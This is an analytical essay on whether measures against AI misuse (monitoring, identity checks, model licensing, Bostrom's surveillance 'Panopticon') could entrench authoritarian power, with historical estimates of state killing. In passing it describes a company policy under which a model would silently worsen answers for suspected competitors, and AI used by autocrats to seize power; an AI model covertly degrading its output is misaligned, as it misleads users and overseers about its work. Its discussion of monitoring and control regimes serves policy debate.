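# Can responses to AI misuse entrench authoritarian power?

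## The argument and its terms

Governments and AI companies can try to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI to do harm by monitoring what people ask AI systems, checking customers' identities, requiring licences to build or release powerful models and, in a crisis, issuing emergency orders. Each measure gives someone the power to observe, refuse or command. Some writers, including some inside AI companies, argue that this power could do more damage than the crimes that prompted it. They point out that states have killed more people than terrorists, and that security powers tend to remain after the danger that justified them has passed. Their opponents reply that there is no alternative to a stronger state if a technology enables small groups to commit mass killings.

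Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, raised this worry in his July 2026 essay *All Watched Over*. He recalls "the long history of using threats to take away people's freedoms" and gives two American examples: McCarthyism, the hunt for communists in the early Cold War, and the National Security Agency surveillance that Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013. Barak accepts that the threats were real. There were many Soviet spies, he writes, and the agency was dealing with real terrorist organisations, "but in hindsight we realized that the tradeoff wasn't worth it." He offers no tally to support this historical claim, which could turn out wrong. He also calls the risks of AI real and asks for investment in safeguards, but he rejects the pursuit of perfect safety against every risk, "real and imagined".

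His longer essay from the same month, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), describes one way the trade might go wrong. A terrorist group uses AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage. The US government panics and withholds all new models from the public. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, then run only inside the companies that build them and in national security agencies, and a secret arms race with China follows. Barak presents this speculation as a rough outline. It shows how a limited attack could matter less than the later decision about who may hold the technology.

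### Terms

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause serious harm. Unless otherwise stated, those people are criminals, terrorists or other non-state actors.

*Authoritarian power* is government power that courts, elections, a free press or rival institutions cannot effectively check or remove. It comes in degrees, and a country can hold regular elections while parts of its security apparatus are accountable to no one. To *entrench* power is to make whoever holds it harder to remove, intentionally or not. For example, a legislature can pass a law in good faith that later makes a worse government harder to remove.

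An *emergency power* is an exceptional legal power that a government may use during a declared or claimed emergency, with fewer checks than usual. Some of these powers need no formal declaration of emergency.

A *surveillance-based safety measure* works by identifying people or by observing what they do with AI or computing hardware. Examples include know-your-customer rules, which require a provider to verify its customers' identities and keep records of them, and a company's monitoring of conversations for signs of weapons work. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons doesn't meet this definition, and neither does stockpiling vaccines, because these measures don't identify anyone. Barak gives a good reason why refusals alone may not be enough. He argues that a North Korean intelligence officer who risks only a refusal may as well try an American model, whereas one who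 fears detection has to consider that trying it could ruin the whole plan. Even people who dislike surveillance still use it because it deters misuse in a way that refusals don't.

### Two dangers under one word

Writers on AI often use "misuse" for two different things. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats them in separate chapters of his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. One chapter covers individuals and small organisations that gain the means of large-scale destruction, and the other covers larger, established actors that use AI to wield or seize power. He thinks people should also worry about the seizure of power, "likely substantially more so". Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and he argues that capable AI would remove the limit this sets on them, since people sometimes refuse. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist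 Party at the top of his list of concerns, followed by democracies with advanced AI. Democracies have safeguards that normally keep the army and the intelligence services from turning on the population, but AI tools that need very few operators could get round them. He also lists AI companies, including his own.

Measures meant to stop terrorists from misusing AI can also strengthen an autocrat. To keep a dangerous ability away from weak actors, a government or company gives fewer people full access to a model and collects more information about everyone else. Both changes help someone who wants to take control. The few who keep full access gain an advantage over those who lost it. A company's records of who asked what, gathered to find bomb-makers, can also help to find dissidents. Restricting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's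 supervision, removes a tool that neither the company nor the state could switch off.

The safeguards also restrict outsiders more than officials, because an official with lawful authority over the system can ask for a version without the refusals built into a public chatbot. Barak expects "significant pressure to deploy reduced-refusal models in classified settings", since soldiers and analysts need systems that follow clear and predictable rules. Reliable refusals still help somewhat, because an official plotting a coup would have to obtain the unrestricted version, and more people might hear of it. But they offer little protection against a government that carries out routine repression through its normal chain of command.

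Distributing the technology freely carries the opposite danger. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post about weapons that make attack easier than defence, assumes that advanced AI could make cheap and extremely destructive weapons possible, and that the cost of training a given system falls quickly as algorithms improve. If both are true, a government that refuses mild controls now and lets dangerous systems spread will later have to police many more people and machines, and do so more intrusively. Barak describes the problem as a choice between control and distribution, and expects neither extreme to end well.

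### The premises

The argument that responses to misuse can entrench authoritarian power has four premises.

1. Governments that nobody can check have done more harm than terrorists and criminals.
2. Powers that governments take in an emergency tend to persist and to spread to other uses.
3. Responses to AI misuse create powers of this kind.
4. Other measures can reduce misuse while creating less power.

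The conclusion is that anyone judging a safety measure must weigh the power it creates as well as the harm it prevents.

The comparison of harms is based on past deaths. Terrorists have so far used guns, explosives and occasionally chemicals, so their past death count may be a poor guide to the harm they could do with better tools. AI may also improve the tools of states.

The claim that a power persists and the claim that it spreads to new uses need separate evidence. Historians and economists call it a *ratchet effect* when government power grows in a crisis and then shrinks only part of the way back. *Function creep* is the use of data or powers for purposes other than the one for which a government or company introduced them. A power can outlast its emergency without acquiring a new use, and police can find new uses for a database without any change to the law behind it.

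The argument depends heavily on the step from history to AI, because "powers of this kind" covers a wide range of measures. A company that keeps customer records and hands them over only on a judge's warrant has little in common with a ministry that can detain people without trial. Someone who accepts everything about the history of emergency rule may still deny that it applies to an identity check. The analogy needs separate support for each measure, and it may well hold for only some of them.

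If a milder measure works as well, the harsher one is unjustified. A *sunset clause*, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, might also preserve a measure's benefit while lowering its long-run risk. But if nothing milder works, the power may be worth accepting despite that risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some technology will make the devastation of civilisation very likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. If he is right, milder measures will not always be enough.

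### A weak version and a strong one

The conclusion as stated makes only a weak claim. It asks people to consider the risk that new powers will be abused, and they need only concede that some such risk exists. Barak holds this version. He wants restrictions "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks", and he accepts monitoring if only AI monitors read users' data, a clear specification sets out what they may report, and the company faces strict limits on how long it keeps anything. These conditions may not be firm, since whoever writes the specification can rewrite it, but they are an attempt to get the same protection with less risk of abuse.

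On the strong version, the harm usually exceeds the benefit. An example with invented numbers shows how much more this requires. Suppose a monitoring scheme lowers the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from two in a thousand to one in a thousand. In expectation it saves 1,000 lives a year. Suppose it also raises, by one in ten thousand a year, the chance of a regime that goes on to kill ten million. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, which cancels the lives saved. A slight change in the political risk would then determine whether the scheme was harmful or worthwhile, yet nobody can measure a change of one in ten thousand in the risk of tyranny. The calculation also leaves out repression that stops short of killing, which counts against the scheme. And it leaves out the possibility that a successful attack would drive a frightened government to seize new powers, as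 in Barak's scenario, in which case preventing the attack protects liberty too.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends a strong version of the argument against Bostrom. It maintains that even if a catastrophic technology is coming, "setting up a panopticon would probably do more harm than good". A state that must watch everyone has to stay in power to do so, and will therefore suppress dissent. Its mandate to block dangerous inventions also lets it block anything that might shift power away from its rulers. Nothing in the design confines the state to its original task, and states have a long record of massacres within their own borders.

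These are good reasons to fear a world government that records every person continuously, but they apply less well to smaller measures. One commenter replied that stronger surveillance could be temporary and limited to particular activities. Others replied that Bostrom analyses the global panopticon more than he recommends it. The essay itself grants that the best opposing case is for somewhat more oversight of specific technologies such as nuclear weapons, bioweapons and AI. The strong version of the argument is much less convincing as a general rule than as an objection to total surveillance.

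### Who has made the argument

This worry predates the present AI industry. Writing for Econlib in 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan described a "particularly scary scenario" in which exaggerated fears of doomsday become the rationale for a world government, and so for totalitarianism. He guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and then lasting a thousand years or more. He added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

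Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, applied the idea to AI regulation in July 2023. He criticized *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for advanced models and a regulator or licensing system to enforce them. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that a general-purpose model resembles a computer or a pen, in that its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must keep the public from using the full model and allow access only to a narrow service based on it. Howard expects the insiders who keep the full model to become far more powerful than everyone else, and people who want power to try to join them, bribe them or rob them. In his view, the licensing board that decides who may build such models becomes perhaps the most powerful body in the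 world. Regulators would also have to police computers in private homes, because volunteers can link ordinary gaming computers to train a model together. Howard quotes the AI policy researcher Yo Shavit, who had called such policing of personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

Howard would regulate uses instead. He proposes liability for those who do harm, disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and tighter security for equipment such as DNA printers. His argument is weakest where it assumes that regulators want certainty. A rule can be worth having even if it only makes an attack less likely, and such a rule need not cover every gaming computer. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast of less than a 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. That reason for waiting has become much less convincing.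 By July 2026, Barak could cite an OpenAI model that had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. Howard's point about unequal access does not depend on the forecast, and faster progress makes it more urgent.

Where Howard feared the companies most, Joe Burton, a professor at Lancaster University, focused on governments. He wrote for The Conversation in November 2023, as the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Burton uses *securitisation* to mean presenting a technology as an existential threat. He warned that governments could use it as an excuse "to grab power" or to misuse AI themselves. The article documents earlier government misuse of AI but gives no case in which talk of existential risk led to a seizure of power, so his warning was a prediction at the time. He still wanted national authorities to invest in their ability to test and verify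 AI systems, and to leave fear out of it.

By 2026 the complaint focused more on AI companies' everyday decisions. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced systems could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and understands why people who fear these want to centralise access. But he objects that centralising access lets a handful of private firms decide who may do frontier research. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen the model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objected mainly to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make the decision. He proposes a well-funded public research commons, with access to frontier-scale computing, to counterbalance the power of these firms.

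Konwinski writes about corporate power, which is not authoritarian power in the sense defined above, but the two are connected. A government that wants to watch or direct the use of AI can do so more easily with five companies that already log their customers' requests than with thousands of independent developers who log nothing.

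## The case for surveillance against mass-casualty attacks

Suspicion of new state powers would be much harder to defend if anyone with a grudge could kill millions of people, rather than the hundreds or thousands that terrorists can kill at a time now. Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the fullest account of that possibility. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. He attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck, since people have not been especially careful.

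### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example is an altered history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In this history, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers the method and convinces the American government that it works.

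The government then has no good options. It can close every university physics department, but the excluded students will guess the reason, and scientists abroad will find the same method. It can confiscate glass and batteries, but people will hide some. In the optimistic version, the government loses a few cities and then turns to paid informers, police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and on-the-spot execution for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, society splits into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. He writes that we were lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

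The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If so, the world would almost certainly have to leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition" to escape devastation, which he defines as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

He defines the default condition, the world as it is now, by three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. No mechanism reliably makes states cooperate where their vital security interests are at stake. Human motives vary so much that some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it.

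### People whom no punishment deters

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, though this is a guess and he offers no data for it. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, one in a million is about 8,000. To kill 15 per cent of humanity, or some 1.2 billion people, each of them would have to kill about 150,000. They would not need to know each other or coordinate. If only one in a thousand of them managed an attack, there would be eight attacks, and each would have to kill 150 million to reach the same total.

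A technology can be a black ball because it is very easy to use or because a single use is very destructive. Suppose that five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from one release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years. The second case is more relevant to AI, since the usual fear is that AI will help a few determined people make a pathogen, and few expect it to let almost anyone build a bomb.

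A police force that stopped 99 per cent of 8,000 attackers would let 80 through, and one that stopped 99.9 per cent would let eight through. If a single successful attack were enough to devastate the world, the police would need a more than 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each attacker to have an even chance of stopping them all. Even well-run states don't come close to stopping that share of would-be murderers.

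### Why milder measures fall short

Bostrom considers less drastic responses before turning to surveillance. Halting invention is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy might delay the spread of a dangerous idea, but other people can discover it independently. Szilard also had to tell colleagues why they should stay silent, which spread the knowledge further. Restricting materials works well when they are rare, as enriched uranium is, but fails when much of the economy uses them. Deterrence fails against people who accept their own destruction, even if the police catch every one of them afterwards. Risk assessment helps only if it leads to some other countermeasure.

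Bostrom also considers making people less murderous. This would be welcome, but even great success would barely reduce the danger under his assumption about how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with an unknown technology. Nobody knows that number, so he suggests treating each tenfold range (one to ten, ten to a hundred and so on) as roughly equally likely to contain it. If 8,000 people were willing to attack, they would cover nearly four of those ranges. Halving their number to 4,000 removes less than a third of one range, which lowers the risk by about 8 per cent. Bostrom's own rough figure is 5 or 10 per cent.

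The remaining option is to stop attackers during their preparations, which Bostrom calls preventive policing. It must work in every country, because if one person with a pathogen can kill billions, a single country that declines to watch its citizens endangers all the others. Bostrom says that such a country would be a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. The argument for domestic surveillance therefore also supports having a power that can impose surveillance on other countries.

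His reasoning depends heavily on requiring a general solution, meaning one that would work for any black ball. He rejects secrecy, deterrence and control of materials by that standard, but each could still be sufficient for a particular danger. He acknowledges that surveillance has a similar limit, because it works only if the preparations take some time, can be observed, and look different from innocent activity.

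### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive surveillance might involve. Everyone wears around the neck a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer through the tag or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may remove the tag only in places where other sensors can see them. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation requires them, and software and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other ways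 such a system could be used.

Bostrom says that continuously monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to about 140 dollars per person per year. This was slightly wrong at market exchange rates when he wrote it. Monitoring the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about 1.08 trillion dollars, or 1.2 per cent of a world GDP of about 88 trillion. The claim holds if GDP is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, which raises the total above 130 trillion. Growth has since made it roughly true at market rates as well. Monitoring 8.2 billion people would cost about 1.15 trillion dollars, just under 1 per cent of the 2025 world GDP of about 117 trillion.

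The figure of 140 dollars is an assumption about future prices and is not derived from the cost of devices, computing and staff. The average also hides large differences between countries. In countries where yearly output is 1,000 dollars a head, 140 dollars is about a seventh of it, and these countries would have to take part too.

He adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money even if it prevented no catastrophe, because it would be so useful for ordinary law enforcement. But that saving depends on using a system built to prevent mass murder to catch burglars and drug dealers, which makes function creep part of the plan. This use also goes beyond his main argument, which supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns. A finance ministry that paid for the tags out of savings on crime would have a strong incentive to keep widening the list of offences.

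A better argument for the Panopticon is that the alternative in a crisis might be mass detention. A state that can see what suspects are doing has less reason to jail them on weak evidence. Without universal monitoring, a frightened state could jail anyone who, according to some unreliable indicator, had a more than 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

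### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He deliberately says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance and world government, because people already know them well, and he warns readers not to infer that he finds those objections weak. He writes that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments" on whether the world should build such systems. But he claims that the hypothesis gives a reason in their favour, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

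He does list some of the dangers. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone else. If a bad ideology took hold in a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. He also recognises that surveillance does little to reduce dangers from states. If a new weapon gave an advantage to whichever country struck first, watching citizens at home would not remove the temptation to strike, and might make things worse. He notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

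Bostrom writes in the paper that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. This should worry anyone concerned with authoritarian power, because the argument doesn't require the superpower to be legitimate or removable. Bostrom doesn't recommend this outcome, but the hypothesis alone gives no reason to prefer an accountable protector to an unaccountable one.

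### The incentives of a state that watches everyone

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok expects a panopticon to do more harm than good. He grants for the sake of argument that a black ball exists, then considers how a state strong enough to stop it would behave.

Tabarrok first argues that the state would suppress dissent to stay in power, even if its rulers cared only about their mission. He guesses that at least 15 per cent of the population would resent and resist such control. Bostrom counts the death of that share of humanity as devastation, so a purge of dissenters could itself be the kind of disaster the state exists to prevent. Tabarrok argues that rulers would also block inventions that threatened their position, and points to Europe's feudal dynasties, which lost influence when merchants and industrialists grew rich. This reasoning applies fully to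 a world state with a monopoly on force, but it has little to do with a rule that makes a DNA company check its customers, since no government's survival depends on that rule.

The next objection concerns loyalty. A government that could reduce the risk of catastrophe may not choose to, and Tabarrok accuses Bostrom of confusing ability with willingness. States with ample power to tax carbon emissions instead subsidise fossil fuels, because organised interests benefit and the costs fall on everyone else. A world government would face the same pressures with fewer competitors and more distant voters. The objection also applies to modest measures. An industry can capture a licensing office and use it to keep out competitors, and a police force can neglect bioterrorism in favour of cases that please a minister. The damage is smaller, however, and courts, elections and other countries can still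 correct it.

Bostrom would address the problem of loyalty through technical and institutional design. He suggests that several independent parties might have to consent before the system operates, and that each official should see only the information needed for a given decision. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen goes further and asks whether anybody could build "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the median citizen, but that he has seen far less abuse than he would have predicted in 2000. He is encouraged that most past systems had little outside oversight, because this leaves many designs untried.

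But the comparison with Apple supports Tabarrok as much as Nielsen. Apple answers to courts, its customers can leave, and it cannot arrest anybody, whereas a system that could stop every attacker would need the power to arrest, and nobody could leave it. Nielsen concedes the difference in power and offers no worked-out design. For now, provably beneficial surveillance is a research proposal, so the case for a panopticon cannot rely on it.

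Tabarrok then argues that the surveillance state would seek dangerous technology. It would need superior weapons to conquer or deter every other state, and Bostrom allows that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal in case anyone tried to break away. It would also need an AI that had access to most of what humans see and hear and was connected to armed police. AI safety researchers worry about far less dangerous arrangements. Such a state would look for black balls because they would help it stay ahead of its subjects. This is a strong argument against a world state, but it applies to smaller measures only where the agency that restricts a technology also develops it in secret, as a defence ministry might.

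Bostrom argues in a note that if an AI police force could suppress any resistance and robots could replace workers, a ruler could kill much of the population without provoking a revolt or wrecking the economy. He adds that the same technology would often weaken the motive, since a ruler who was already secure and rich would gain little by killing. That may be true of a calculating ruler, but it gives no protection from one who hates part of the population.

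Tabarrok's last step is that most dangers have narrower remedies. Vaccines and better protective equipment, for example, also defend against a pathogen, and they don't require watching anyone. He also argues that faster progress makes the world safer because it brings each antidote sooner. This works only if every dangerous technology has an antidote, which he assumes, and if the antidote arrives in time. Faster invention also brings the dangers sooner, and a vaccine does little good if it arrives a year after a pandemic's deaths. But his point about surveillance requires much less. If a narrow remedy exists for the danger people actually face, a general one is far less necessary. His earlier steps question modest measures, but this one supports them.

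He does have one argument against modest rules, which is that the people who obey them tend to be those who would have done no harm. If governments banned a cheap way to enrich uranium with lasers, companies like GE and Hitachi would give up peaceful uses, while North Korea and Iran would ignore the ban. This is a serious objection to bans that only work if dangerous people obey them. It is weaker against a duty on suppliers to run checks, because a terrorist who needs to buy DNA or rent a model from a law-abiding company faces the check even if he ignores the law himself.

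In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, adds that surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to stop, because totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people who would destroy civilisation. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists. And on Bostrom's assumption about tenfold ranges, the effect would have to be very large to matter. Doubling the residual from 8,000 to 16,000 raises the risk by about 8 per cent, and even a tenfold increase raises it by only about a quarter. The model is crude, but its results suggest that the best reason to avoid totalitarianism is the harm it does to its subjects.

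Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could identify the catastrophic ones and avoid developing them. Bostrom had already noted that studying a risk can produce dangerous information. A good map would help attackers find these technologies, so somebody would have to guard it.

### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

A more limited proposal is to deny terrorists the most dangerous tools. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies to AI the methods that states use to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the wrong hands. It recommends that states limit the spread of technologies that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe, but that technologies favouring defence spread widely.

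They think AI often favours attack. A new pathogen copies itself while scientists work on a treatment. Power stations and water plants may run software with known flaws for years, because operators cannot interrupt the service or the software's maker has closed. An attacker needs only one flaw, so a defender has to fix them all. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is much less exposed. The balance between attack and defence therefore depends partly on maintenance, which governments and companies can improve.

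Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls on AI chips, on models and on how people use them. Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips, track their locations and inspect data centres for smuggling. AI companies would protect their models' trained parameters, and countries would agree not to release open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist. Companies would also filter dangerous requests and verify researchers' identities before giving them access to hazardous biology. Hendrycks and colleagues want security strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists. They consider it implausible to keep out the best foreign intelligence services, and warn that trying would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend.

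Hendrycks and colleagues propose monitoring mostly chips and companies, which falls far short of a panopticon. They prefer legal liability to government licensing of AI developers. They also reject a single state project to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, partly because rivals would try to sabotage it. In a table of low, medium and high control, they recommend the middle option every time. Their proposal thus avoids most of Tabarrok's objections, which concern a state without rivals. It still creates new powers. For example, they suggest that chips should need regular authorisation to keep working, which would give whoever grants the authorisation the power to refuse it.

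They say that "nonproliferation is not a permanent solution to malicious use". It gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. But they name no condition for ending the controls, and a temporary measure needs one. The controls on chips will also weaken as training becomes more efficient. If a dangerous model costs a billion dollars to train today and the cost halves every year, it will cost about a million in ten years. Inspectors who once had to watch only a few huge data centres would then have to watch thousands of ordinary ones, and eventually the home computers that worried Howard.

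### When only a few hold the power

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* draws a harsher conclusion from this problem. The forum post argues that a central authority must get the most powerful AI first and use its advantage to stop anyone else from building a dangerous version. It claims that defence cannot keep up, because an attacker can choose the weakest point or release two pandemics at once, while a defender must prepare for everything. It also argues that mutual deterrence cannot last once many people have the weapons, since one of them will eventually be irrational. The author expects the American and Chinese governments to act as the central authority. Ordinary people could still use AI for medicine and much else after the authority had made it safe.

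The post calls the resulting concentration of power "probably ok" because advanced AI would create so much wealth that a tiny fraction of it could give everyone a very good life. Even if a handful of people controlled everything, only a few of them would need to be slightly generous. The others could not easily push those few aside, because the generous ones would also have terrible weapons and could threaten to retaliate, much as North Korea's nuclear weapons deter the United States.

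A commenter answers that people also have an urge to dominate others, and that in many of them it is stronger than the urge to help. Comfort that depends on a ruler's goodwill ends when the goodwill does. The commenter also argues that the North Korean example supports the opposite conclusion, because the weapons protect the regime from foreigners and its citizens have nothing to threaten it with. This reply seems right, because the post shows that a benevolent oligarchy would have the means to be kind but describes no way for the public to remove an oligarchy that isn't benevolent.

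The commenter then overstates the case by claiming that cheap offensive weapons are good for freedom because rulers had to take ordinary people seriously once a peasant could learn to shoot a knight. Unlike a rifle, which lets its owner threaten one oppressor at a time, an engineered pandemic kills the oppressed along with everyone else, so a population can hardly use it to bargain with its government. If such weapons became cheap, the most likely political effect is that the public would beg for protection.

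### Prevention now or a crackdown later

Moderate early measures could also avert the kind of panic that Barak describes, which should appeal even to people who care more about liberty than security. Bostrom argues that a well-intentioned surveillance project that starts in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a worse one that starts in a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues don't use this argument, although it would support the controls they propose.

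He also thinks it may be impossible to wait for a threat to appear before building a surveillance system, because a reliable one would take years to build and the warning might be very short. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain how to use it to kill millions the next. So he considers building the capacity for intrusive surveillance in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He recognises that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and he quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, who warned in 2013 that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands.

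Whether early measures protect liberty depends on how much they reduce the chance of an attack and on what tools they leave for a government that wants to crack down after one. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of a mass-casualty attack in the next ten years is 10 per cent, that early controls would cut it to 5 per cent, and that any attack has a 50 per cent chance of causing a lasting crackdown. The controls then reduce the risk of a crackdown after an attack from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, so they are good for liberty if the chance that they grow into repression on their own is below about 2.5 per cent. If they only cut the chance of an attack to 9 per cent, that threshold falls to 0.5 per cent. If they halve the chance of an attack but leave tools that raise the chance of a crackdown after one from 50 to 80 per cent, the threshold is 1 per cent.

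Nobody knows the true figures, and the evidence for the crackdown is so far a thought experiment about ruined cities. But the calculation differs for two kinds of early measure. Screening DNA orders for known pathogens could prevent an attack, and it would give a later government little to use against its opponents. A surveillance network on standby might prevent more attacks, but if it missed one, the government would have both a reason to switch it on and the means to do so. The risk of a future crackdown is therefore a good argument for measures like DNA screening, but it is close to self-defeating as an argument for the Panopticon, which would contain most of the machinery of the crackdown it was supposed to avert.

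## How many people states, terrorists and criminals have killed

The first premise is that unchecked governments have done more harm than terrorists and criminals. Death counts for the twentieth century as a whole support this even on low estimates, but counts for individual years don't always. In both 2024 and 2025, armed groups deliberately killed more civilians than governments did, and several times as many people die in ordinary murders as in both kinds of killing combined. The comparison also depends heavily on which deaths count as killing.

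### Rummel's total

The largest figures for state killing come from the political scientist R. J. Rummel. He used the word *democide* to mean a government's killing of unarmed people outside combat. It covers massacres, executions and genocide, as well as deaths from forced labour or hunger where Rummel judged that officials wanted people to die, or knew their policies would kill people and continued them. *Death by Government* (Rummel 1994) puts the total at 169,198,000 deaths from 1900 to 1987, or about 1.9 million a year.

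Rummel's totals are estimates, despite their precise digits. He did no archival research. He collected thousands of estimates from other people's books and articles, took a low, a high and a plausible middle figure for each episode, and added up the episodes. He chose 61.9 million for the Soviet Union from a range of 28 to 127 million, and thought the world total could conceivably be as high as 360 million.

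Rummel later raised his total for the whole century from 174 million to 262 million. According to his website, *20th Century Democide*, he added 38 million for the famine under Mao, which he had previously counted as zero, and 50 million for the European colonies, where he had previously counted 870,000. These two additions make up a third of the final total. Rummel (2005) explained in an email that he revised the colonial figure after studying King Leopold's rule in the Congo. But nobody took a proper census of the Congo before the 1920s, so historians can only guess how many people died there, and many of them died of disease or before 1900.

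Adding up other people's estimates gives an accurate total only if their errors cancel out. Before the Soviet archives opened around 1990, estimates of Soviet killing came mostly from émigrés, memoirs and gaps in the census, and many were much too high. Rummel attributed about 39 million deaths to the labour camps. The records historians have since studied show roughly 1.6 million deaths in camps and labour colonies between 1930 and 1953. Those records are incomplete, partly because camp commanders released prisoners who were about to die, but the missing deaths can hardly explain a gap of about 37 million.

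Death tolls estimated from gaps in census figures can also mislead. The demographers Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver warned in 1985 that estimates of Soviet losses depended heavily on the birth and death rates a writer assumed to be normal, and that some writers had confused people who died with children who were never born.

In a 2004 article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, the historian Tomislav Dulić checked Rummel's figures for Tito's Yugoslavia. He found that Rummel had relied on poor and partisan sources and greatly overcounted the victims. Rummel replied that errors in one case didn't overturn his general finding that governments kill more people the more power they have. This is a reasonable defence, since a ranking of regimes can hold even if the totals are badly wrong. The comparison with terrorists also holds despite such errors because the gap is so wide, but the margin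 over ordinary murder is much smaller.

### Lower estimates, and the problem of famine

Timothy Snyder, a historian of Eastern Europe, estimated in the *New York Review of Books* in 2011 that Stalin's regime deliberately killed about six million people. The figure rises to nine million if it includes foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps. His equivalent figures for Nazi Germany are 11 million and just over 12 million noncombatants, compared with Rummel's 21 million. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino, in *Final Solutions* (2004), gives ranges of 10 to 20 million for the Soviet Union under Stalin and 10 to 46 million for China under Mao.

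The death toll in Cambodia is less contentious. The demographer Patrick Heuveline simulated the country's population and estimated between 1.2 and 2.8 million excess deaths under the Khmer Rouge, with a median of 1.9 million. Rummel's figure of 2 million is close to the median here. For these four regimes together, the lowest of the other scholars' figures add up to about 28 million deaths and the highest to about 81 million.

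Famine explains most of that spread. China's Great Leap Forward was Mao's attempt to industrialise the countryside rapidly between 1958 and 1962. Estimates of excess deaths during this period range from about 15 million to 45 million or more. In *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), Frank Dikötter estimates 45 million deaths, including 2 to 3 million people whom officials and militiamen tortured to death or summarily killed. Nearly all the rest starved or died of illness. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda objected that Dikötter had assumed an implausibly low normal death rate and so counted some ordinary deaths as famine deaths.

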